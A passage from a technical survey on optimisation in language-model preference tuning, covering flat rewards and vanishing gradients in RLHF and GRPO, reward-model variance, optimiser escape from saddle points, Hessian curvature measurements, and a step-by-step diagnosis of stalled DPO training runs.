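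The case for correcting every ranking also depends on whether the probability of a whole response is a good measure of what the model has learned. A chatbot can give good advice about VPNs without assigning one particular long paragraph a higher probability than "You're welcome." Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. When they trained Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers at each stage, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. Later, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. Similarly, when they reduced the reference model's influence on the loss, the models that moved furthest from the reference ranked more pairs correctly but won fewer comparisons.

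## Flat reward and near-deterministic policies in reinforcement learning

RLHF trains the language model to raise the expected reward of its own responses, so its loss has no weight that shrinks as the margin grows. Its gradient can still vanish, because it depends directly on the probabilities of the responses. The gradient is largest when two responses are both likely and the reward model scores them differently.

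### The gradient for one response

Suppose each possible response to a prompt has its own logit θ(y) and earns a reward r(y). The expected reward is

V = Σ π(y) · r(y)

A small increase in θ(y) raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other π(z) at the rate π(y)π(z). Multiplying each change by its reward and adding them up gives π(y)r(y) − π(y)V, so

∂V/∂θ(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

The difference r(y) − V is called the advantage of the response. If one response has almost all the probability, V almost equals its reward and its advantage is close to zero. The other responses may have large advantages, but their probabilities are tiny. The gradient is therefore close to zero even if the dominant response has a low reward. It is also close to zero when all the likely responses have the same reward, however evenly the probability is spread among them.

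The table compares this gradient with DPO's at the first step, using β = 0.1. For DPO, the best response is paired with one of the others and labeled as preferred.

| Probabilities | Rewards | Policy gradient on the best response | DPO gradient on the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0.0099 | 0.05 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

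The largest possible value is 0.25 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the last row, two responses are again likely, but they earn the same reward and the better response is rare. DPO's dataset already contains the rare response, so the model doesn't have to generate it and the gradient doesn't shrink.

### Corners that lie at infinity

The possible probabilities of three responses form a triangle, and with more responses they form a higher-dimensional simplex. At each corner, one response j has all the probability. Moving probability from j to another response i changes the expected reward V at the rate r(i) − r(j). If j is neither the best nor the worst response, V rises in some directions and falls in others, but the corner is not a saddle point of V as a function of the probabilities because these slopes aren't zero.

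A deterministic policy, which is a corner of the probability simplex, can be a saddle point of the training dynamics. Under natural gradient ascent, which corrects for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities, π(y) changes at the rate π(y)(r(y) − V), where V is the policy's expected reward. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. Near the corner, the probabilities of responses with higher reward than the dominant one grow exponentially, while those of responses with lower reward shrink toward zero. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies such corners as sinks or saddles in a related setting, where an internal representation adapts along with the policy. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent follows a similar but not identical equation.

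With one logit per response, softmax gives every response a positive probability at finite logits, so the policy can only approach a corner, where one response has probability 1. The gradient of the expected reward V is then zero at finite logits only if every response's reward equals V, in which case V is the same for every policy. Expected reward therefore has no saddle points at finite logits, only plateaus that stretch towards the corners. A neural network can add saddle points through its shared parameters, as it can in DPO.

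### How long it takes to leave a corner

For two responses whose rewards differ by d, let p be the probability of the better one. Under ordinary gradient ascent with very small steps, p grows at the rate 2d · p²(1 − p)². Under the natural gradient, it grows at the rate d · p(1 − p). Ordinary gradient ascent is therefore much slower when p is small, because its rate has an extra factor of p. The table gives the time (step size multiplied by number of steps) until the two responses are equally likely, for d = 1 and, in DPO, β = 0.1.

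| Better response starts at | Policy gradient | Natural policy gradient | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 | 52 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 | 84 |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 14 | 218 |

The units depend on the reward scale and on β, so the columns are best compared by how fast their values grow. The policy gradient's wait is inversely proportional to the starting probability, so it grows much faster than the wait near the saddle point of a² − b², which increases only logarithmically as the starting distance shrinks.

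Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. For step sizes up to 1, training from some starting points stays near a bad corner for at least C/(d · π(y*)) steps, where y* is the best response, d is its lead over the next best and C is a constant. They also tried larger steps and normalised gradients, but neither worked well even in simple problems.

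With three or more responses, training can move towards the wrong corner first. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 steps to escape a suboptimal corner. This happens because V is 0.149 at the second starting point, so the gradient is 0.0085 for the best response and 0.038 for the second best. The policy therefore moves towards the second-best response first, and once that response dominates, the best one has an advantage of only about 0.1, which makes displacing it slow.

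Training does eventually converge to the maximum reward. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best response during training. If training starts with K equally likely responses, the bound is 5K²/t. This is too loose to be useful for language models, since K is already 10 billion for two-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000.

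Starting from a uniform policy doesn't guarantee reasonably fast training when decisions come in long sequences. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with at most three actions per state where ordinary policy gradient needs a number of steps that is exponential or worse in the horizon length, even with exact gradients. The states form a chain, and the time to learn a state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places earlier. RLHF usually scores each response once, as a whole, and a policy with one logit per response has no such chain. The result therefore shows that policy gradient can be very slow, but it doesn't estimate how long RLHF takes.

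*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) traces the slow escape to the responses that are worse than the dominant one. These worse responses pull V below the dominant response's reward, which gives the dominant response a positive advantage, and it grows quickly because its probability is already high. The paper's method shrinks the contribution of rare responses with negative advantages. For the limit where the method removes every negative advantage, the paper proves an upper bound on the time until the best response catches up with the dominant one or training leaves the region near the corner. The bound requires the best response to have a reasonable share of the remaining probability. It grows with the logarithm of the initial ratio of the dominant response's probability to the best response's. It is also inversely proportional to the initial total probability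 of all responses other than the dominant one, so it is still large when training starts very close to the corner. The paper also gives a counterexample with shared parameters, where the method can settle on a suboptimal policy. In a small neural network trained on images of digits, however, the method recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary policy gradient.

### Low reward variance

A language model rarely puts nearly all its probability on one long response, so a weak gradient is more likely to come from responses having equal rewards. With one logit per response, the squared length of the gradient is Σ π(y)²(r(y) − V)². Since π(y)² ≤ π(y), this is at most Σ π(y)(r(y) − V)², the variance of the reward. A near-deterministic policy is a special case where this variance is small because the model nearly always gives the same response.

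Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extended this to networks that generate text token by token. For one prompt,

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · J · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output and J measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model that consistently gives mediocre answers gets almost no signal. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch and so leaves such a prompt's share of the update negligible.

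They then looked for these prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no variation. In NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

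The correlation could reflect poor exploration, since a model can't learn from good answers it never samples. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues turned classification datasets into reinforcement learning problems with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They pre-trained each model to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set for some examples. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach high reward on those examples in reasonable time, while SFT quickly learned them. This is strong evidence that the flat objective is an obstacle even without poor exploration.

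They also tried the standard ways to speed up training on NarrativeQA. The table shows the best of three settings for each adjustment.

| Training method | Average reward on the training set |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.10 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.05 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 0.08 |
| Bonus for entropy (more varied output) | 0.08 |
| SFT first, then reinforcement learning | 0.54 |

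Changing the temperature or entropy can make the gradient larger, but there are so many possible outputs that the gradient is unlikely to point towards good ones. SFT works because it supplies examples of good outputs. After a short SFT phase, with 40% of the usual steps on 1% of the prompts, the reward reached 96% of its level after a full phase. None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences.

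#### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) filled that gap, although it used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, counts how many pairs of responses the model ranks correctly but doesn't measure how far apart their scores are. The paper proves that the time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least as fast as the initial reward variance to the power −1/3, even with a KL penalty. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum tenfold, and the actual time may be much longer.

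The main experiment used several reward functions on the same scale to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Five were reward models trained on different mixtures of data, one was the true reward from ArmoRM, and another kept the true reward's ranking but compressed the differences between scores.

| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66% |
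| Reward model trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. These correlations rest on only a handful of reward functions, one of them built to be accurate and flat. With longer training, the imperfect models became less effective because the language model began to exploit their errors.

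Compressing the reward model's scores would not harm DPO if the model were used only to label the better response in each pair, because the labels depend only on the ranking.

### What the KL penalty changes

RLHF usually subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference model. In the gradient, this replaces r(y) with

r̃(y) = r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

and V with the average of r̃. The factor π(y) remains. At the first step the trained model equals the reference model, the logarithm is zero and the penalty has no effect on the gradient. It therefore can't help a model whose reference already neglects the good responses.

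Later in training, the KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference, but only weakly when the policy is nearly deterministic. Suppose two responses each start with probability 0.5, and the better one has fallen to 0.001. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the penalty raises the effective gap to 1.69, which increases the gradient on the better response from 0.0010 to only 0.0017.

The penalty has a greater effect on where training ends, because it moves the optimum from a corner to the policy in DPO's derivation, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), which has finite logits. With one logit per response, this is the only critical point, because the gradient is zero only when the penalized reward r̃ is the same for every response. If the better of two responses has probability 0.001 under the reference model and β is 0.1, its optimal probability is 0.96 for a reward gap of 1. For a gap of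 0.5 it is only 0.13, so a run that levels off there has converged rather than stalled.

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. Mei and colleagues proved that the bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but the rate depends on the smallest probability that any response reaches. That probability is tiny for whole responses from a language model, which is consistent with the entropy bonus failing on NarrativeQA.

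### Groups in which every answer earns the same reward

Developers of reasoning models often use problems with checkable answers, so that a simple rule can replace the reward model. A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model generates a group of G answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

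The division removes the scale of the rewards, so two answers with rewards 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages as two with 0 and 1. But if all the rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, and standard code sets the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) shows that the group's reward objective then becomes constant in the parameters. This is a flat surface rather than a saddle point, because no change in the parameters raises or lowers the objective.

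If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Probability of a correct answer | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The same percentages apply to easy prompts, with the probability of a wrong answer in the first column. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that GRPO's gradient is largest when the probability of a correct answer, p, is 0.5, where the reward variance peaks. At p = 0.01, the expected gradient is small but not zero. An all-wrong group at that probability has missed the correct answers, and more samples can recover the signal. More samples can't help when p is exactly zero, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that training then never starts to improve.

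If the code includes a KL penalty, that penalty is the only training signal left for prompts whose sampled answers all receive the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checked this by drawing 512 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and selecting problems on which the rewards didn't vary. The advantages vanished, and the KL term, which pulls the model back towards the reference, dominated the update.

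#### Replacing or recovering the missing signal

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps generating answers to new prompts until the batch is filled with groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. Without this filter, the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, so fewer prompts contributed to each update. Adding dynamic sampling to a Qwen2.5-32B system raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The system already included several other improvements, so dynamic sampling alone might produce a different gain.

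The same experiments show that language models can become nearly deterministic during reinforcement learning. In the early GRPO runs, the entropy of the output fell quickly and some groups contained nearly identical answers. *DAPO* attributes this partly to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the upper limit to 28% increased entropy and, in the same series of additions, moved the score from 36 to 38.

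Dynamic sampling has not always helped. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it improved the training objective but not task accuracy, and it used more computation. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave the worse ones. *DAPO*'s rule removes whole groups of answers, so the two filters may have worked differently.

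*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards hard prompts instead of learning from them, and proposes sampling more answers where they are needed. At p = 0.01, going from 16 to 64 answers cuts the share of wasted groups from 85% to 53%. But hard prompts may not justify the extra sampling. In the sample-difficulty study, training on easy and medium problems gave better results than training on the full dataset. When the model did solve a hard problem, it had sometimes guessed the answer or used faulty reasoning, which GRPO then reinforced.

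Other methods change the advantage. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. In expectation, the updates from all-wrong groups then raise the chance that at least one of G answers is correct. But a single such update only makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and provides no information about which answer is correct. RL-ZVP builds advantages from the entropy at each token. When *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added it to a GRPO system, scores rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points across two small Qwen3.5 models and three kinds of task.

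A stronger model can supply the missing correct answers. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds a supervised loss on a teacher's correct solutions, but only for prompts where all the model's own answers were wrong. This resembles the short SFT phase that worked on NarrativeQA, except that it happens during RL instead of before it. Using a teacher doesn't always help, though. In the comparison with RL-ZVP, a method that put the teacher's targets in the loss scored below GRPO for both models on all three kinds of task.

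## What optimisers do near a saddle point, and how to detect one

A different optimiser can help near a saddle point, because the update rule determines how long training takes to leave, but it can't help where the reward is flat.

### How a small displacement grows

Suppose the loss has curvature −λ along one direction at a saddle point, and let z be the distance of the parameters from the saddle point in that direction. The loss changes by about −λz²/2, so its slope is −λz. A gradient step of size η subtracts η times the slope:

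z_new = z + ηλz = (1 + ηλ)z

Each step multiplies z by the same factor, so z takes about ln(z₁/z₀)/(ηλ) steps to grow from z₀ to z₁. A smaller learning rate η slows this growth but can't prevent it (Cai, Huang et al., 2026, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*).

In the two-factor example Δ = ab with β = 0.1, λ is 0.05. The table shows approximately how many steps a and b take to grow from 0.001 to 1 at a learning rate of 0.0001.

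| Update rule | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1,400,000 |
| Gradient descent with momentum of 0.9 | 140,000 |
| Adam, no gradient noise | 10,000 |
| Adam, noise ten times the average gradient | 100,000 |
| Newton's method with absolute curvatures | 10 |

These figures are for a single preference pair, a constant learning rate and a start exactly along the downhill direction. They are also based on a constant loss weight, which is nearly true here because the weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.475.

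The least realistic assumption is that one product has to supply the whole margin, because a LoRA adapter contains many products. If 10,000 of them add up to a margin of 1, each entry only has to reach 0.01. Plain descent still needs 460,000 steps to reach that value, but Adam needs about 90.

### What the escape guarantees cover

Lee and colleagues' theorem for random starts rules out permanent trapping at a strict saddle, but it doesn't limit how long the parameters can stay near one. On the functions that Du and colleagues built, parameters leaving one saddle point end up very close to the line that leads into the next, so each escape takes a multiple of the time the previous one took.

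Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) solved this problem in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* by adding a small random push whenever the gradient becomes small, which moves the parameters far enough from any saddle point for the optimiser to escape. For losses whose gradient and Hessian change smoothly, the number of steps then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters.

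Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations*, give a version with explicit constants. Each escape attempt lasts

T = (8ℓ/√(ρε)) · ln(16dM/δ)

steps, where d is the number of parameters, ε is the gradient length that counts as small and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The constants ℓ and ρ limit how fast the gradient and the Hessian can change, and M is the maximum number of attempts. With ℓ = ρ = 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and a starting loss 1 above the lowest value, an attempt takes 2,084 steps for 1,000 parameters and 3,345 for 7 billion. The size of the model therefore matters little. But the bound allows for 1.28 million attempts, and its total grows faster as ε shrinks than the one from Jin and colleagues. It can't predict the length of a real training run.

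All these results concern strict saddles. Rawal and DeWeese derived escape times for deep networks in which the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε. The escape time doesn't depend on ε when r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) when r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. Their proof covers squared loss in the limit of very small steps, but DPO's product examples follow the same pattern. If Δ = abc and each factor starts at 0.001, plain gradient descent needs about 200 million steps, compared with 1.4 million for two factors at the same learning rate.

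### Minibatch noise and momentum

Small batches add noise to the gradient, and this noise can replace the deliberate push if it has a component along the escape direction. Suppose this component has a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step. With λ = 0.05 and η = 0.0001, the accumulated noise has the same effect as starting about 0.0016 from the saddle point. The noise prevents permanent trapping but barely shortens the escape, since plain descent would still need around 1.3 million steps to reach a distance of 1.

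Minibatch noise doesn't move the parameters away from the LoRA saddle point where both factors are zero, because every batch gives a zero gradient there. Training needs a random initialisation to avoid this point or an added perturbation to leave it.

Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous update to the current one. Near a saddle point, successive updates point the same way and accumulate, so the growth per step rises from ηλ to about ηλ/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.9, escape is about ten times faster. Some implementations instead average past gradients, multiplying each new one by 1 − μ, which cancels the gain. An engineer comparing two momentum settings therefore needs to know which form the code uses.

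### Adam and Muon

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. When the gradient is steady, this ratio is close to 1 in size, so each parameter moves by about η per step, however small the gradient is. In the two-factor example, a and b move by 0.0001 per step, which gives the 10,000 steps in the table.

Noise reduces this advantage because it increases the average squared gradient without increasing the average gradient. If the noise is ten times as large as the average gradient, a typical step makes only a tenth of the progress it would make without noise. Adam also adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator. When Δ = ab, the starting gradient is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the constant hardly matters. When Δ = abc, the starting gradient is 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the constant shortens the step by about a sixth.

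The rescaling also changes the effect of weight decay. Under plain descent, decay stronger than 0.05 turns the saddle point in the two-factor example into a minimum. AdamW, the common variant of Adam, applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient. At a displacement of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the gradient moves each parameter up by 0.0001 per step, while the decay moves it down by 0.00000001.

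For each weight matrix, Muon scales the accumulated gradient to length 1, then applies a polynomial five times to bring its singular values close to 1. Each application multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.4, so a direction with a thousandth of the gradient's length ends up with almost half the step of a dominant direction. This could speed up escape from a saddle point when the gradient along the downhill direction is weak, but it also amplifies weak directions that contain only noise.

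Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, argue that Muon's escape time doesn't depend on the number of parameters D, whereas AdamW's does. In their simulations, with matrix dimensions from 256 to 8,192, AdamW's escape time grew in proportion to the dimension unless the curvature was extremely weak. Muon's stayed constant or fell. They write that AdamW's time scales as D/λ², but their theorem proves only that it grows at least as fast as √D. They also say that the escape time of random perturbation methods depends polynomially on D, but that is not true of Jin and colleagues' method.

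They then ran both optimisers on a matrix factorisation task, starting a rank-64 model in a rank-2 subspace. The model's effective rank rose sharply within 20 steps under Muon but slowly under AdamW. This experiment is their most relevant to LoRA, whose adapters are also products of two matrices.

Long and colleagues pre-trained LLaMA-160M on web text for 10,000 steps. They paused training and plotted the loss around one matrix in the tenth layer, moving along two directions taken from its average gradient. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, and the variation along the main direction fell by two orders of magnitude. The plots don't show that AdamW was near a saddle point or that Muon had left one, because Long and colleagues did not measure Hessian eigenvalues, and gradient directions need not have negative curvature. The model is also small by current standards, and the training involved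 no preference data.

### Methods that use the curvature

Newton's method divides the gradient along each direction by the curvature. Near a saddle point, the curvature is negative in some directions, and dividing by it reverses the step and sends the parameters straight to the saddle point. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead. In the two-factor example, each full step then doubles the displacement, so ten steps are enough.

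Mudrik and colleagues add a penalty on negative eigenvalues to the loss, so that a typical saddle point is no longer a critical point. The method works without random pushes, but each step requires all the Hessian's eigenvalues, and computing them takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. For one rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per step. The published tests use small numerical examples.

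The method also has a weakness with LoRA. Its analysis assumes that the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian changes to first order as the parameters leave the saddle point. Reversing the signs of both LoRA factors leaves their product unchanged, so the loss and its Hessian eigenvalues are symmetric around the point where both factors are zero. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero at that point, and the augmented loss keeps the same critical point.

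Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses curvature indirectly. At each step it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original position. In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) reports that image classifiers trained with extra weight on rare classes converged to saddle points in the loss for those classes, and that SAM improved accuracy on the rare classes.

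SAM does not help near every saddle point, however. If the parameters are 0.001 from a saddle point in the downhill direction and the SAM radius is 0.05, the uphill move crosses the saddle point and ends 0.049 on the other side. The gradient computed there pushes the parameters back towards the saddle point. Unless something else pushes them away, they stay within about 0.05 of it.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tried SAM in preference tuning. They trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, using the same SAM radius of 0.05. Adding SAM raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.1 to 34.9 and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36.6% to 38.6%. The Arena-Hard score fell from 21.0 to 20.1. They did not test whether either run approached a saddle point, so the gains could have other causes.

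### Curvature measured in language models

Cho and colleagues also estimated the lowest Hessian eigenvalues of language models trained with DPO, apparently the only such estimates published. They used the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates extreme eigenvalues without building the full matrix, and averaged the results over batches from 1,000 training samples.

| Training method | Largest eigenvalue | Average of the top five | Lowest eigenvalue | Lowest relative to largest |
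|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 149.6 | 103.4 | −143.1 | 0.96 |
| SimPO | 158.8 | 98.9 | −106.9 | 0.67 |
| Their own method, GAPO | 145.1 | 94.9 | −81.4 | 0.56 |

The negative curvature after DPO is almost as strong as the positive curvature, but without a gradient norm this doesn't show that the model was at a saddle point. The measurement also covers only the output layer.

DPO can produce this pattern in the output layer without a saddle point. With the rest of the network fixed, the logits are linear in the output weights, so the bending term comes entirely from the softmax's normalising terms. The normalising terms for the preferred response bend the loss upwards, and those for the dispreferred response bend it downwards. If the two responses have similar lengths and token probabilities, their contributions can be similar in size.

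Averaging the lowest eigenvalue over batches exaggerates the negative values further. Suppose one batch has curvatures of 1 and −1 along two directions, and another has −1 and 1. Each batch has a lowest eigenvalue of −1, but their combined loss has no curvature along either direction. Cai and colleagues found this problem in practice. Across ten batches at one checkpoint, the directions with the largest eigenvalue were similar, while those with the lowest were nearly perpendicular to one another.

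They corrected for it in a study of pre-training with over 3,000 checkpoints from models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. Negative curvature was present throughout training, usually at less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature after warm-up, yet training continued normally. A negative eigenvalue is therefore ordinary in a healthy run. The formula for exponential growth assumes constant curvature, but the curvature changes as the parameters move.

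Measurements during supervised fine-tuning differ by model and data. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) found that the ratio of the most negative eigenvalue's magnitude to the most positive eigenvalue stayed relatively high in RoBERTa but declined in GPT-2L and BART. Zhang and colleagues followed LoRA training on MNLI within a 24-dimensional subspace. Under one training condition, all negative eigenvalues had disappeared by the middle of training, while two others ended with averages of 3.0 and 4.3 negative eigenvalues. Some of the remaining negative curvature was tiny, with a lowest eigenvalue of about −0.000002 in the condition that averaged 4.3.

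The largest model with a published Hessian spectrum is OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) used ten Lanczos iterations on Wikipedia text and found very large negative eigenvalues. These describe the curvature of the finished model's next-token prediction loss, and are little evidence about the objective used in its post-training.

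No published study seems to have tracked the lowest Hessian eigenvalue of a language model's loss through a DPO or RLHF run. The closest measurement for RLHF is of a reward model in a simulation. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) repeatedly retrained this model, a small neural network, on the outputs of a policy with ten-dimensional actions. The lowest Hessian eigenvalue of the reward model's loss was negative at all 81 checkpoints and reached −10.2.

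### Diagnosing a stalled run

#### Start with the training log

An engineer should first plot the loss weight s, the gradient norm before clipping and the log-probabilities of both responses. Clipping caps the norm, often at 1, so norms of 50 and 1 look the same afterwards. The plot should also include the learning rate, because a schedule that has decayed almost to zero stops training regardless of the gradient.

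A falling loss weight is normal. *LSC-DPO* reports that it stays relatively high early in DPO training, then declines and levels off. It signals a problem when the weight approaches zero on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. By then the curvature has also shrunk, so a better optimiser has no strong downhill direction to follow.

If the margin is still growing but the preferred response's log-probability is flat or falling, the loss has not stalled. The likely causes of the flat or falling log-probability are overlapping gradients or a preferred response whose probability is already close to 1.

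#### Measure how far the gradients cancel

If the weight is healthy and the gradient is small, the next check uses separate gradients for a sample of pairs. Dividing the length of their average by their average length gives a cancellation ratio:

R = ‖average gradient‖ / average of ‖gradient‖

R is 1 if all pairs have the same gradient. If the gradients cancel completely across the dataset, R is still about 1/√N for a random sample of N gradients of similar size, which is 0.06 for 256 pairs. An R close to 1/√N that keeps falling as the sample grows indicates that the pairs' gradients are cancelling.

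The same comparison also works within a single preference pair. If the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses are both large but their difference is small, the two responses are too similar for the model to separate easily. In RLHF, the corresponding check is to measure how much rewards vary among answers to the same prompt.

#### Estimate the lowest eigenvalue

Cancellation can occur at a minimum or at a saddle point, so distinguishing them requires the Hessian. The full matrix is far too large to compute, but its product with a vector v is affordable:

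Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ − hv)) / 2h

Approximating a Hessian-vector product by finite differences takes two gradient computations, and automatic differentiation can compute the product exactly. The Lanczos algorithm needs only such products. The Hessian has to be that of the DPO loss used in training, with the same reference model, and taken with respect to the parameters being trained. For LoRA, these are the two factors, because the saddle point where both factors are zero doesn't exist in the coordinates of the full weight matrix.

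*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) gives practical settings for LoRA: 32-bit precision, repeated correction of rounding errors between the Lanczos vectors, and about 500 training samples. That sample size was enough for the largest eigenvalue. The lowest one is more sensitive to the choice of batch, so Cai and colleagues use a different procedure. They add a trial amount of positive curvature c to the Hessian and repeatedly update a test vector, drawing a fresh batch each time:

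x_new = x − η(Hx + cx)

x grows past a set limit if c is too small to offset the negative curvature, and stays bounded otherwise. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values for c therefore locates the lowest eigenvalue, and ten rounds narrow the range about a thousandfold.

Random probes are a poor substitute. Alpay and Alakkad compare the loss at a point with its values a short distance away on either side, along random directions. In a model with a million parameters, a random direction captures on average only a millionth of the curvature along any one eigenvector. Their probes work on their quartic test functions because nearly every direction curves downwards at the origin. Their error bound also doesn't guarantee that a probe will meet the detection threshold, so the method can miss a saddle point even when a probe points in exactly the right direction.

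A negative eigenvalue indicates a saddle point only if there is a critical point nearby. Dividing the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue estimates how far away that point is. At a = b = 0.001 in the two-factor example, the estimate is 0.0014, which matches the true distance to the saddle point. On Feng and colleagues' probability map, which has no critical point, the estimate at (0.9, 0.9) is more than 1, too far for an estimate based on local curvature to be reliable.

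#### Push the parameters and restart

The final test restarts training from four copies of the same checkpoint. One copy is unchanged. Two get small, equal pushes in opposite directions along the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue, and the fourth gets a push of the same size in a random direction. All four need the same batches, learning rate and optimiser state. The unchanged copy is needed because restarting alone can revive training, for example by resetting Adam's averages or repeating the warm-up.

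At a strict saddle point, a push either way along the escape direction lowers the loss, and the advantage over the unchanged copy then grows. On an ordinary slope, one push lowers the loss and the opposite push raises it. The immediate drop at a saddle point can be tiny (0.00025 for a push of 0.1 in the two-factor example), so the comparison has to use the same preference pairs. The random push should take longer to show an effect, because only a small part of it lies along the escape direction.

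| Likely cause | Loss weight | Gradients | Lowest eigenvalue and push test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading weight | Near 0, even on wrongly ranked pairs | Small for each pair, but normal after division by βs | Near 0; pushes change little |
| Responses too similar | Well above 0 | Nearly equal for the two responses in a pair | Usually near 0; pushes change little |
| Conflicting pairs at a minimum | Well above 0 | Large for separate pairs, near 0 on average | Not negative; the loss rises or stays flat |
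| Strict saddle point | Well above 0 | Near 0 on average | Negative on fresh batches; both pushes lower the loss |
| Learning rate too low or clipping too strong | Any value | Not small before clipping | Not needed; change the step size first |

The test can miss a saddle point that isn't strict, such as the one in Δ = abc, because the Hessian there gives no direction for the push. Large enough random pushes can still find a direction that lowers the loss, but it may take several, since half of them raise the loss at first. The average loss can also hide a saddle point that affects only one part of the data, as with Rangwani's rare image classes. If one kind of prompt has stopped improving, the gradient and eigenvalue checks are worth repeating on those prompts alone.

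## Changes to the loss, the data and the starting model

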